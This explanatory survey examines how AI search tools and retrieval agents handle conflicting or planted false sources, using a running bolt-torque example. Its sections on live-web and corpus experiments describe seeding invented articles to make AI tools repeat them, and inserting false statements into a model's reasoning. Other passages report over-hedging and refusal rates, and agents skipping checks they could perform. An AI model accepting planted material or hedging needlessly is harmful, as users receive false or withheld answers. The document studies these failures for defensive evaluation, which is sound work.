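R = √(243.5 / 2) ≈ 11.0

If the papers had measured the same thing and their errors were normally distributed with the stated size, the ratio for three values would exceed about 1.7 only 5% of the time, so a ratio of 11 needs an explanation.

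If the third paper measured the crystal close to absolute zero and the other two measured it at room temperature, all three can be right. The two room-temperature values have a mean of 106 pm/V and a χ² of 0.5, so R = √(0.5/1), or about 0.7. The overall mean of 70 pm/V does not describe the crystal at either temperature, so a model that averaged the sources would give a value that nobody had measured.

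A high ratio can also mean that the papers understated their uncertainties, and a low ratio doesn't guarantee accuracy. If three documents copy 28 Nm from the same false summary and no other document gives a torque, the ratio is 0. The ratio also can't be calculated without stated uncertainties, which a torque summary is unlikely to give.

Given enough independent sources, a system can flag values far from the rest as likely errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* tests this on artificial collections of about 1,300 records, in which 15% of the values were wrong. Comparing reports of the same material found 58% of all errors, and 86% of those in materials with more than ten reports. It could not detect errors in materials with only one or two reports, and more than half the materials had just one. A bolt's torque may likewise appear in only one manual, leaving little to compare with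 a false summary.

When no second source gives a value, other facts can sometimes show whether it is correct. In the real database, one piezoelectric coefficient, which describes how a crystal deforms in an electric field, was listed as 10.73 pm/V. Two other constants from the same paper implied a value of about 103 pm/V. The almost tenfold difference suggested a unit error. The supplier task in *DRNOISE* requires similar reasoning from delivery records.

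### Conflicts in ordinary search results

Web pages also disagree in many other ways. Cattan and colleagues took the 458 questions in *CONFLICTS* from existing datasets that seemed likely to produce conflicting results. Each question came with an average of about nine web pages, most from Google searches. Two annotators classified every case, discussed their disagreements and passed the result to a third for review. The researchers also specified how a model should respond to each type.

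| Type | Questions | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Give a direct answer without adding doubt |
| Complementary answers | 115 | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest information |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the inaccurate source |

Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines push unreliable pages out of the top ten. Their example of misinformation, which resembles the mislabelled crystal data, is a page that attached a genuine date to the wrong event. The question was when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, and the page gave May 30, 2017. That was the date of the last episode, and the season had begun on April 4.

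On the 228 questions with a single correct answer, models included that answer in 87% to 92% of their responses. Most agents did far worse with a false document in *DRNOISE*, but 161 of these 228 questions involved no conflict. A response also counted as correct if it gave the right answer alongside a wrong one. For example, one response said that the *Prison Break* season premiered on April 4 and "was released on May 30".

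A stricter measure was whether the response handled the conflict appropriately. With an ordinary prompt, models did so for 59% to 68% of the 458 questions. When the researchers told the models the type of conflict, scores rose to between 88% and 91%. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human judgement on 89 of 100 examples.

The benefit of knowing the type of conflict varied greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in reasoning mode, handled only 36% of the conflicting-opinion questions appropriately with the ordinary prompt, but 88% when told the type. For outdated information and misinformation combined, its score rose only from 74% to 80%. A model that knows a question is a matter of opinion mainly has to present both sides, while a model that knows one source is wrong or out of date still has to work out which one.

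### Choosing an answer or reporting the conflict

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when its sources conflict. Cattan and colleagues describe earlier studies of debatable questions in which researchers prompted models to point out the disagreement. Other researchers assumed that each question had one correct answer. Those who test models with planted values generally assume the same and count anything other than the correct value as a failure.

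Which position is right depends on the evidence. If the corpus contains the revision C manual and a record showing that the summary copied the wrong table row, the agent shouldn't present 28 Nm as equally credible to 24 Nm, because the mechanic would then have to resolve a conflict the agent could have resolved. If the corpus contains only two unsigned notes, the agent should report both values. If the question doesn't name a revision, the agent should give the torque for each one.

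Cattan and colleagues examined 40 inappropriate responses from their best model. On debatable questions, the model often presented only one side or heavily favoured one. On questions with no conflict or with outdated sources, it often hedged or listed several possible answers. Asking the model to identify the type of conflict before answering raised its score on conflicting opinions from 36% to 73%, but lowered its score on questions without a conflict from 78% to 75%. A general instruction to look for disagreement can therefore make a model hedge unnecessarily.

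The stakes matter too. Let p be the probability that the agent's preferred value is correct, L the cost of acting on a wrong value, and c the cost of having the mechanic check. If a check always finds the right value, the agent should give its answer without asking for one only when

(1 − p) L < c

If a damaged bolt costs 50 times as much as a check, p must exceed 98%. The rule also requires the agent to estimate p accurately. Repeating the question doesn't do this reliably, since Julka found that a system can give the same wrong answer five times in a row.

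Someone building a database can also leave a doubtful value out for now, which a mechanic waiting to tighten a bolt can't do. Datta describes a pipeline that can hold such a value for review and record the reason. This caution kept out many correct values and still let errors through. The pipeline withheld or rejected about half of the candidate values, yet only 51% of its output matched a hand-checked reference set in every field, and it recovered only 48% of the values in that set.

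*DRNOISE* is right to require one answer, because its truthful records are enough to refute the false claim. But its two main scores give an agent that reports an unresolved conflict no more credit than one that fails in some other way, even though reporting the conflict is safer than confidently answering 28 Nm. A test could measure both skills by running each task twice, once with the deciding evidence in the corpus, when the agent should choose an answer, and once without it, when the agent should report the conflict. An agent that always chose an answer, or always reported a conflict, would fail half the runs.

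### Invented facts on the live web

Researchers lose most of this control when they test deployed search tools. They can publish a page, but they can't decide where it ranks, remove competing pages or see everything the tool retrieved.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026) published 27 articles in April 2026 about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing subject. They asked ten AI search tools about each topic every day for a week. The articles contained distinctive phrases and figures so that the researchers could recognise the material in a response.

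| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Later responses citing one | Later responses repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Eight tools cited the invented concept, including the four English-web tools that Southern (2026) singled out in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. Southern also noted that the other topics mostly failed to catch on.

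The percentages in the table cover only responses from the day a tool first cited an article on the topic onward, and they exclude tools that never cited one. Across all 1,004 responses, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, 32% of 2,100 responses cited an article and 29% repeated a planted detail.

The opinion articles may have done poorly because they had to compete with earlier discussion on the web. But the invented product, like the concept, had no earlier coverage, and it still did much worse than the concept. Questions about the product asked for recommendations, so the tools could answer with real products. The topic, the amount of competition and the kind of question all changed together, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated one cause.

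More importantly, no true source contradicted the invented concept. A tool that described it from the only available pages accepted false information too readily, but it had not chosen a false value over a correct one. The researchers also counted a planted detail even when the tool warned that it had little support.

In another part of the study, the researchers published two conflicting articles about each of five little-known places, one on a site that the tools often cited and one on a site that they rarely or never cited. In all five cases, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in responses. The choice of sources can therefore settle a conflict before the language model has anything to compare. The experiment doesn't show whether the tools favour accurate sources, because neither article in a pair had better evidence.

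Search tools can also keep citing false material after it has been deleted. The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days and continued asking questions for four more. At the end of those four days, one tool, Doubao, was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept. A search tool may likewise go on repeating a false torque figure for some time after the website's owner corrects it.

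Live tests rarely include a correct source that competes with the false one, partly because false answers to real questions could hurt someone. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) required that each false claim not already exist. One example is that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. The researchers discarded a claim that an invented aircraft outperformed its competitors because it might appear in searches about real aircraft. They also dropped an invented medical regimen that could have harmed people who came across it. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude questions where a false value would compete with a correct one.

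### An official denial against planted stories

A test by the marketing software company Ahrefs more closely resembled a real conflict. PPC Land's *what ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about ai search* describes how the company invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei and asked eight AI tools 56 questions about it. In the second phase, Ahrefs published an official page denying various claims, along with three other sources that contradicted each other. Almost every tool used invented details from those three sources despite the denials.

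In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the official page stated, for instance, that the company did not produce a "Precision Paperweight" and had never been acquired. Such denials rule out a claim but may not supply another answer. If someone asks who founded a company and the official page only says that one story is false, the only names still come from the competing stories. *DRNOISE* is similar in that only the false document answers the question directly.

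The correct answers are also hard to determine because Xarumei did not exist, so its official page was as fictional as the others. A tool might reasonably rely on a company's own website for information about its products, but it had no independent evidence that this website was genuine. Ahrefs also added the official page and the conflicting stories at the same time, so comparing the two phases can't show whether the denials reduced the damage from the stories.

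Models sometimes replied that a question's premise was false. For example, before Ahrefs added the new sources, when asked about Xarumei's workshop in Nova City, California, GPT-5 correctly replied that no such city exists.

### Chatbots, search engines and state propaganda

Deployed tools did much better on false stories that someone had already investigated. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

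In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR counted a response as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the beginning, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the question about the monastery.

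NPR also tested Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and examined the AI summaries that the first three show above their results. The summaries succeeded more than half the time overall, but less often than the chatbots. Google's summaries succeeded on most questions. Bing's failed on most of the questions where they appeared, but they appeared for fewer than half of the questions, so this result comes from a small sample.

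To compare AI tools with ordinary search results, NPR looked only at complete failures. A chatbot or summary failed completely if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood. AI summaries failed completely more often than search results. Chatbots failed less often, even though the test was fairly generous to search engines. A results page passed if it contained a single sound link, even if a user would have had to pick that link out from several false ones.

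In one of the narratives, Chinese state media and affiliated accounts exaggerated how many people had signed a petition to remove Taiwan's president. In NPR's test, ChatGPT traced the figures to those accounts and pointed out that they did not come from audited petition data. In examples NewsGuard published, other tools accepted such figures. Asked in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited Russian state media for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Copilot cited an article that put the number at 8 million, also a little over a third of the population. The two sources could look like independent support for one estimate, but both repeated the same false claim.

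Some chatbots put caveats so late in their answers that a reader might already have accepted the false claim. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story, and gave no caveat until the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count responses like this as successes.

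The 180 chatbot responses cover only 15 narratives, so the average is less precise than you might expect from the number of responses. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, and that some responses marked as failures provided useful context and links. The chatbots still usually rejected these 15 stories, but the small number of narratives and Google's objections are good reasons not to treat three-quarters as a general success rate.

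### Comparing the audits over time

Chatbots appeared to do worse in earlier NewsGuard audits. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of prompts in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise links the increase to fewer refusals and to web access.

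Fewer refusals explain only part of the rise. In 2024, chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the false claim in 18%, or about 26% of their answers (18/69). In 2025, they answered every prompt and repeated the false claim in 35%. Answering every prompt at the 2024 error rate would have raised the overall rate from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual increase. Web access may account for some of the rest. But the prompts that chatbots refused in 2024 may have been harder than the ones they answered, and the false claims had changed by 2025.

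The failure rate of about a quarter in NPR's test does not show that chatbots improved over the following year, because the questions and scoring were different.

### Why chatbots did better here than in *DRNOISE*

With a false summary in the corpus, GPT-5.4 answered only about 16% of the *DRNOISE* tasks correctly. The gap between that and NPR's three-quarters probably has several causes. NewsGuard had already published a fact-check of each narrative, and other news outlets may have done so too. A chatbot could therefore reject a narrative after finding one article, whereas an agent in *DRNOISE* had to piece together a refutation from scattered records. When *DRNOISE* added a report that stated the truth directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 63%, much closer to the chatbots' result.

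A working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, supports this explanation. It found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR saw something similar with Claude, which cited state-aligned sources more often in responses that failed to debunk a story. This does not prove that those sources caused the failures, because stories with few published rebuttals would tend to produce both more state-aligned citations and more errors.

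The source of a story may also have helped models identify it as false. A model can learn in training that certain outlets spread propaganda, and a question about a war or a disputed petition may make it more cautious. The *DRNOISE* summary, by contrast, came from an invented trade publication with no reputation and covered mundane matters such as late deliveries. Commercial search engines also try to demote unreliable pages. An organisation's own archive, such as the Wyoming transport department's manuals and reports, is unlikely to have outside fact-checkers, and its search system may give a mistaken summary the same weight as the manual.

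NPR's test cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not control what each tool found. They recorded which pages a chatbot cited but not which others it had retrieved, so they could not tell acquisition failures from use failures. They also could not run a paired test, because they had no version of the web without the false stories.

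## Experiments with remedies and what they show about the cause

If changing one part of a system restores accuracy, that part contributed to the failure. For example, if agents give the false torque because they stop searching too soon, telling them to keep searching should help. If they find the manual but still choose the false value, a better way of comparing passages should help more. The inference is weaker when a remedy changes several things at once, as most do. In *DRNOISE*, giving GPT-5.4 every record restored most of its accuracy, but this removed the search, the short excerpts and the unrelated documents together.

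### Telling the agent to check

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction to the agent. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one on agents that write long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, a language model wrote documents supporting one false conclusion, and the researchers counted the reports that endorsed it. No report endorsed the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did with a single document, averaged over six combinations of agent software and language model.

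The experiments tested two defences on an agent called DeerFlow, with three language models. The first was a prompt telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until primary or independent sources confirmed it. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. In the torque example, the prompt should make the agent look for the manual before it accepts 28 Nm. The checker would instead take the sentence "the torque is 28 Nm" from the report and search for evidence to support it.

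Without a defence, 60% to 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. The prompt lowered this to between 37% and 57%, and the checker to between 20% and 58%. Using both gave the lowest rates for two of the models, down to 15% in one case. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62% with both defences and 57% or 58% with either one alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The checker searched the same collection as the first agent, including the planted documents, so a search for the claim in the report's own words could easily return the summary that the claim came from.

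When their only task was to classify the planted documents, five models with search tools, including the three used in DeerFlow, had identified every one as misleading. The result was unanimous partly because the researchers discarded documents on which any of the five disagreed. Even so, it suggests that the agents often failed to make a check they were capable of.

When the false documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, 85.5% of reports endorsed the conclusion, compared with 40.5% when the documents arrived at the start. An agent that sees a false claim early may have more chance to find evidence against it. But a document that arrives last is also the most recent text in the prompt, which could explain some of the difference.

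Zhu and colleagues measured only whether a report endorsed the false conclusion. A prompt that made agents leave out every uncertain finding would score very well on this measure, even if the reports also left out much true information.

### Does the prompt give away the test?

The instructions that helped most in *DRNOISE* warned the agent about summaries, and the planted document was always a summary. The success of these instructions shows that the agent could find and combine the records, but it doesn't show that they would work as a defence elsewhere.

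A fair test of such instructions would include tasks where the summary is right and a record is wrong. For example, a worksheet might give 28 Nm because of a typing error, and a later engineering summary might correct it to 24 Nm. An agent told to prefer records to summaries might then answer 28 Nm. *DRNOISE* includes no such tasks and reports the prompts' results only for the corpus with the false document, so any harm the prompts do elsewhere is unknown.

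### One agent per document

Another possible explanation is that documents interfere with each other when one model reads them together. A value that appears in three passages may outweigh one that appears in a single passage. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, a system that gives each document to a separate agent.

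For the bolt, one agent reads the revision C table and answers 24 Nm. A second reads the false summary and answers 28 Nm, and a third reads the revision B manual and answers 22 Nm. An aggregator, another call to the same language model, compares the answers and writes a provisional one with an explanation. Each agent then sees this text beside its own document and may revise its answer. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

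The agent with the summary has little reason to give up 28 Nm, because its document plainly supports that figure. The aggregator therefore has to notice that 22 Nm belongs to another revision and find a reason to prefer 24 Nm over 28 Nm. None of the agents can search for more evidence.

The researchers also built RAMDocs, a test with 500 ambiguous questions. One asks when Michael Jordan was born, which has different correct answers for the basketball player and the professor. Each question comes with about 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a valid answer. The rest are irrelevant or contain a false answer that the researchers substituted for the correct one in a real document. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. If a mechanic didn't name a revision, for example, a correct response would give 22 and 24 Nm and leave out 28.

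The table compares MADAM-RAG with a standard system that puts all the documents in one prompt. FaithEval is an existing test in which the documents conflict but only one answer is correct.

| Language model | FaithEval, standard | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, standard | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
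| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gains on FaithEval are large, but the standard system scored lower there than GPT-4o-mini did with no documents (31.0%). On RAMDocs, Llama's gain is nine questions out of 500, which could be chance.

Having the agents read the documents separately was not enough by itself. With Llama on FaithEval, using the aggregator instead of joining the agents' answers into a list raised the score by 19 percentage points, and the extra rounds of debate added 5.3. Part of the aggregator's gain comes from the scoring, because a list that includes the false answer fails automatically.

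In a further test, one document supported each of two valid answers, and the researchers added one to three documents supporting a false answer. The standard system's scores fell by 46%, and MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained the highest. When there were three false documents, counting documents would favour the false answer. The researchers did not require the truthful documents to refute the false answer, so some of these questions may resemble the case of the two unsigned notes, where no method can do better than guessing.

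### Four designs with the same language model

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared MADAM-RAG with three other designs, all using GPT-5-mini. The test had 921 factual questions and a corpus of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For every question, a first search of the clean corpus returned at least one passage with the correct answer.

The standard design reads the top ten passages and answers. An agent can search repeatedly and open documents. MADAM-RAG assigns the top ten passages to ten agents. A recursive language model receives every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to filter and compare them. For the bolt, it might extract every line that mentions the part and then compare the torque values by revision.

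Korn added one false document per question, in two versions. The plain version only stated the wrong answer, while the persuasive version also cast doubt on sources that gave the right one. The middle columns below show how often each design was misled on questions it had answered correctly without the false document, counting only cases where it retrieved that document.

| Design | Correct on clean corpus | Misled by plain version | Misled by persuasive version | Median time |
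|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6.4 s |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11.0 s |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | not given |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 s |

Letting the model search again cut the harm from a plain false document by more than two-thirds and took less than twice as long. A second search helps more with these Wikipedia questions than with the tasks in *DRNOISE*, where agents that could search freely still gave the false value on most of the tasks they had solved without it. For a Wikipedia question, a second search can return another passage that states the right answer, and GPT-5-mini probably remembered many of the answers anyway. In *DRNOISE*, no single record stated the answer, so a second search rarely showed which value was right.

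The search was more likely to return the persuasive version because of its wording, so Korn also compared the versions on questions where the search had returned both. The persuasive version still misled the standard design 32 points more often and the agent 30 points more often. Retrieval was the same in this comparison, so the extra errors came from how the systems weighed the text.

Korn's definition of "misled" hides an important difference, because it can include a response that offers both answers without choosing. Korn also classified every response to the persuasive version, with these results:

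| Design | Gave a wrong answer | Offered several answers | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 668 of 921 (73%) | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| Agent | 270 (29%) | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| MADAM-RAG | 14 (2%) | 52.2% | 19.4% |
| Recursive | 269 (29%) | 1.5% | 0.2% |

By this count, the agent and the recursive model committed to wrong answers equally often. The recursive model leads in the first table mostly because it rarely offered several answers. MADAM-RAG rarely committed to a right answer and almost never to a wrong one.

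MADAM-RAG behaved much the same without any false document, failing to commit to an answer on 41.4% of clean questions. The experiment shows that noticing disagreement and settling it are separate abilities, but it doesn't show that debate in general has this problem. Korn's version used a different language model and showed agents each other's full responses instead of the aggregator's summary. Its aggregator also listed "all correct answers", which suits ambiguous questions but can lead it to list both 24 and 28 Nm when only one value is right.

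Korn acknowledges two possible explanations for the recursive model's result. The model's code may compare sources more carefully, or the false document may matter less among 2,600 passages than among ten. Giving the standard design the same passages would help distinguish these explanations, but about 90% of the passage collections are too long for GPT-5-mini to read in one prompt.

### Calculating the conflict before answering

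A third diagnosis is that systems give one confident answer because nothing in them represents disagreement. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, add a step that calculates how far the passages conflict. A small language model reads each passage, extracts the answer it supports and assigns an evidence score. With M candidate answers and evidence scores e, the system calculates

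S = M + the sum of the scores

belief in an answer = e / S

uncertainty = M / S

Suppose the manual scores 8 for 24 Nm and the false summary scores 8 for 28 Nm. With two candidates, S is 10 for each document. Each document then gives a belief of 0.8 in its own value and leaves an uncertainty of 0.2.

The system then combines the two. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the uncertainty they share is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. By default, the method moves 60% of the conflict into uncertainty:

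combined uncertainty = 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.424

The rest is split equally between 24 and 28 Nm. The system answers directly below 0.35, reports the disagreement from 0.35 up to 0.65, and declines to answer at 0.65 or above. Here it would tell the mechanic that the sources disagree.

A second copy of the false summary can undo this. Adding the copy to the combined result lowers the uncertainty to 0.22 and raises belief in 28 Nm to 0.71, so the system now answers 28 Nm directly. If the system instead combines the two summaries first and adds the manual last, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the system still reports a disagreement. The calculation counts a copy as new evidence, and its result depends on the order in which the documents are combined. Hossain and colleagues list the equal treatment of sources as one of the method's limitations.

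On a set of questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence, 34.8% of the system's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 68.4% for standard RAG and 45.3% for Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of retrieved passages. The system's "conflict resolution" rate was 51.2%, compared with 12.1% for standard RAG and 35.2% for Corrective RAG. This rate counts responses that describe the disagreement without settling it, so a response that correctly chose 24 Nm and ignored the summary would not count.

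The system also declined to answer, or gave no definite answer, on 39.2% of these questions, compared with 5.2% for standard RAG. Some of the fall in unsupported claims must come from making fewer claims, but not all of it, because the factual accuracy score also rose, from 21.3 to 47.1. When the researchers removed the choice between answering, reporting and declining, unsupported claims rose from 34.8% to 54.1%, so having to give a single answer seems to cause many of the errors.

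The researchers tested whether the system was too cautious by asking it questions that need several facts but involve no conflict. The system declined 5.2% of these and matched the reference answer on 53.8%, while standard RAG declined 2.1% and matched 48.2%. Average time per question rose from 1.2 to 2.1 seconds.

### Ranking the sources

Other systems try to choose which document to trust. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first detects whether two documents conflict, then classifies the conflict as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion. For a temporal conflict, it prefers the newest source. For a factual conflict, such as 24 Nm versus 28 Nm, a language model scores each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and the system ranks the documents by a weighted combination of these scores.

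The formula gives a criterion more weight when the documents differ more on it. Suppose the manual and the summary score 0.9 and 0.8 for authority, but 0.2 and 0.9 for recency because the summary is newer. With only these two documents and criteria, the formula would give recency about 99% of the weight and rank the false summary above the manual. A large difference in age doesn't make age a good guide to which torque is right.

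The ranking picked the source that human judges preferred in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly. On a test with 500 questions, most with planted conflicts, the full system answered 71.4% correctly, compared with 53.4% for standard RAG and 65.3% for a single prompt that asked the model to find and resolve conflicts. The single prompt achieved about two-thirds of the full system's improvement over standard RAG. Removing the detection step lowered accuracy by 16.6 points and removing the resolution step lowered it by 13.2, so detecting conflicts helped little without a way to resolve them.

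The system also compares the retrieved documents with the model's own answer and uses the documents' answer when they differ. If the search returns only the false summary, the system will give 28 Nm even if the model's own answer was 24 Nm.

### What a remedy costs when the documents are right

The opposite policy, letting the model overrule its documents, also has drawbacks. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a five-step prompt for this. The model gives the answer that the retrieved text supports, gives its own answer, compares the two, identifies the claim responsible for any conflict, and decides. The fourth step includes checking whether that claim contradicts established history or science.

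If the search returns only the false torque summary, the first step gives 28 Nm. In the second step, the model may recall 22 Nm from revision B. There is no established historical or scientific fact the model can use to choose between them, so the last step may replace one wrong value with another.

The researchers used 2,250 questions, each with an accurate context and an altered one. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

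| Method | Accurate context | Altered context | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 84.9% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| Five-step prompt | 67.2% | 78.1% | 72.2% |

The harmonic mean of two scores a and b is 2ab/(a + b). On this combined measure the methods tie, since the prompt gained 15.1 points on altered contexts and lost 17.7 on accurate ones. But few real collections are half false. If x is the share of questions with an altered context, the five-step prompt does better only when

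15.1x > 17.7(1 − x)

which requires x to exceed 54%. If one question in ten had an altered context, standard RAG would answer 82.7% correctly and the five-step prompt 68.3%.

The prompt probably loses accuracy on sound documents because it encourages the model to reject them. With no documents, Gemini answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly, so its memory was often a poor basis for rejecting a passage. Alternatively, the longer format may have produced answers that the grader could not read. When the researchers replaced the five steps with equally long but pointless ones, accuracy on altered contexts fell to 40.1%, well below standard RAG. Separate scores for questions the model could and could not answer without documents would help distinguish these explanations.

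Much of the gain came from the instruction to overrule the context when it contradicted established facts. Without the five steps, that instruction scored 73.5% on altered contexts, accounting for 10.5 of the 15.1 points gained. The standard prompt had implicitly encouraged the model to rely on the context, which made it easier to improve on. The steps added most when the alteration was a swapped name or a direct contradiction. For altered dates, the alteration most like confusing two revisions of a manual, the steps scored 71.3%, compared with 70.0% for the simple instruction and 68.8% for standard RAG. These differences are too small to establish a benefit.

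Even where the prompt works, the written steps may not produce the answer. Chen and colleagues inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that no conflict existed and that it would trust the context. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models barely changed, although the five steps had improved it by 2 to 5 points. The inserted statement combined a false fact with an instruction, so Gemini's accuracy may have fallen partly because it followed the instruction.

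### How to judge a remedy

If a test contains only false documents, any method that distrusts documents will score well. A fuller set of tests for the bolt would include cases where distrusting a document is a mistake.

| Case | What the system reads | Right response | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False value | Revision C manual and the false summary | 24 Nm | Accepting the summary |
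| Clean | Revision C manual | 24 Nm | Needless doubt or refusal |
| True summary | A correct summary, and a worksheet with a documented typing error | 24 Nm | Distrusting every summary |
| Near miss | Revision B and C manuals | 24 Nm | Using or reporting the wrong revision's value |
| Wrong memory | Revision C manual, with a model that recalls 22 Nm | 24 Nm | Overruling a correct document |
| No deciding evidence | Two unsigned notes | Report both values | Guessing |

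None of the remedies above was tested on all six cases. The wrong-memory case is easy to neglect because it requires a record of what each model answers without documents. *ClashEval* included it and could therefore show that Claude Opus resisted false documents without using correct ones less. In *RAG-Stress*, telling models to prefer their own knowledge made them harder to mislead and only slightly worsened their performance with accurate passages, whereas the five-step prompt worsened it a lot. The loss from distrusting documents evidently varies with the questions and with how much the model already knows.

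Scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other because the studies define success differently. For example, Hossain and colleagues would count the response "The sources disagree: one gives 24 Nm and another 28 Nm" as resolving the conflict. RAMDocs would mark it wrong for including a false answer, and Korn's main measure could count the system as misled. Comparisons of time and refusals are also safe only within a study, where the systems answer the same questions on the same equipment.

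Higher intermediate scores don't necessarily mean better answers. Restricting Wyoming's search to one category raised precision without significantly improving the answers. ConflictRAG scored three times as high as standard RAG on its developers' composite measure, but half of that measure's weight is for detecting and resolving conflicts, and standard RAG has no component for either. ConflictRAG's developers describe the measure as diagnostic and treat correct answers as the main result.

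A complicated remedy should also have to beat a simple one that uses a similar amount of computation. The five-step prompt uses about three times as much computation as standard RAG. To reduce this, Chen and colleagues tried applying the prompt only when a separate check found a likely conflict, which happened for 30% of questions. Accuracy on altered contexts was 68.5%, compared with an expected 67.5% if they had chosen 30% of the questions at random, so the check was barely better than chance at picking the questions where the prompt helped.
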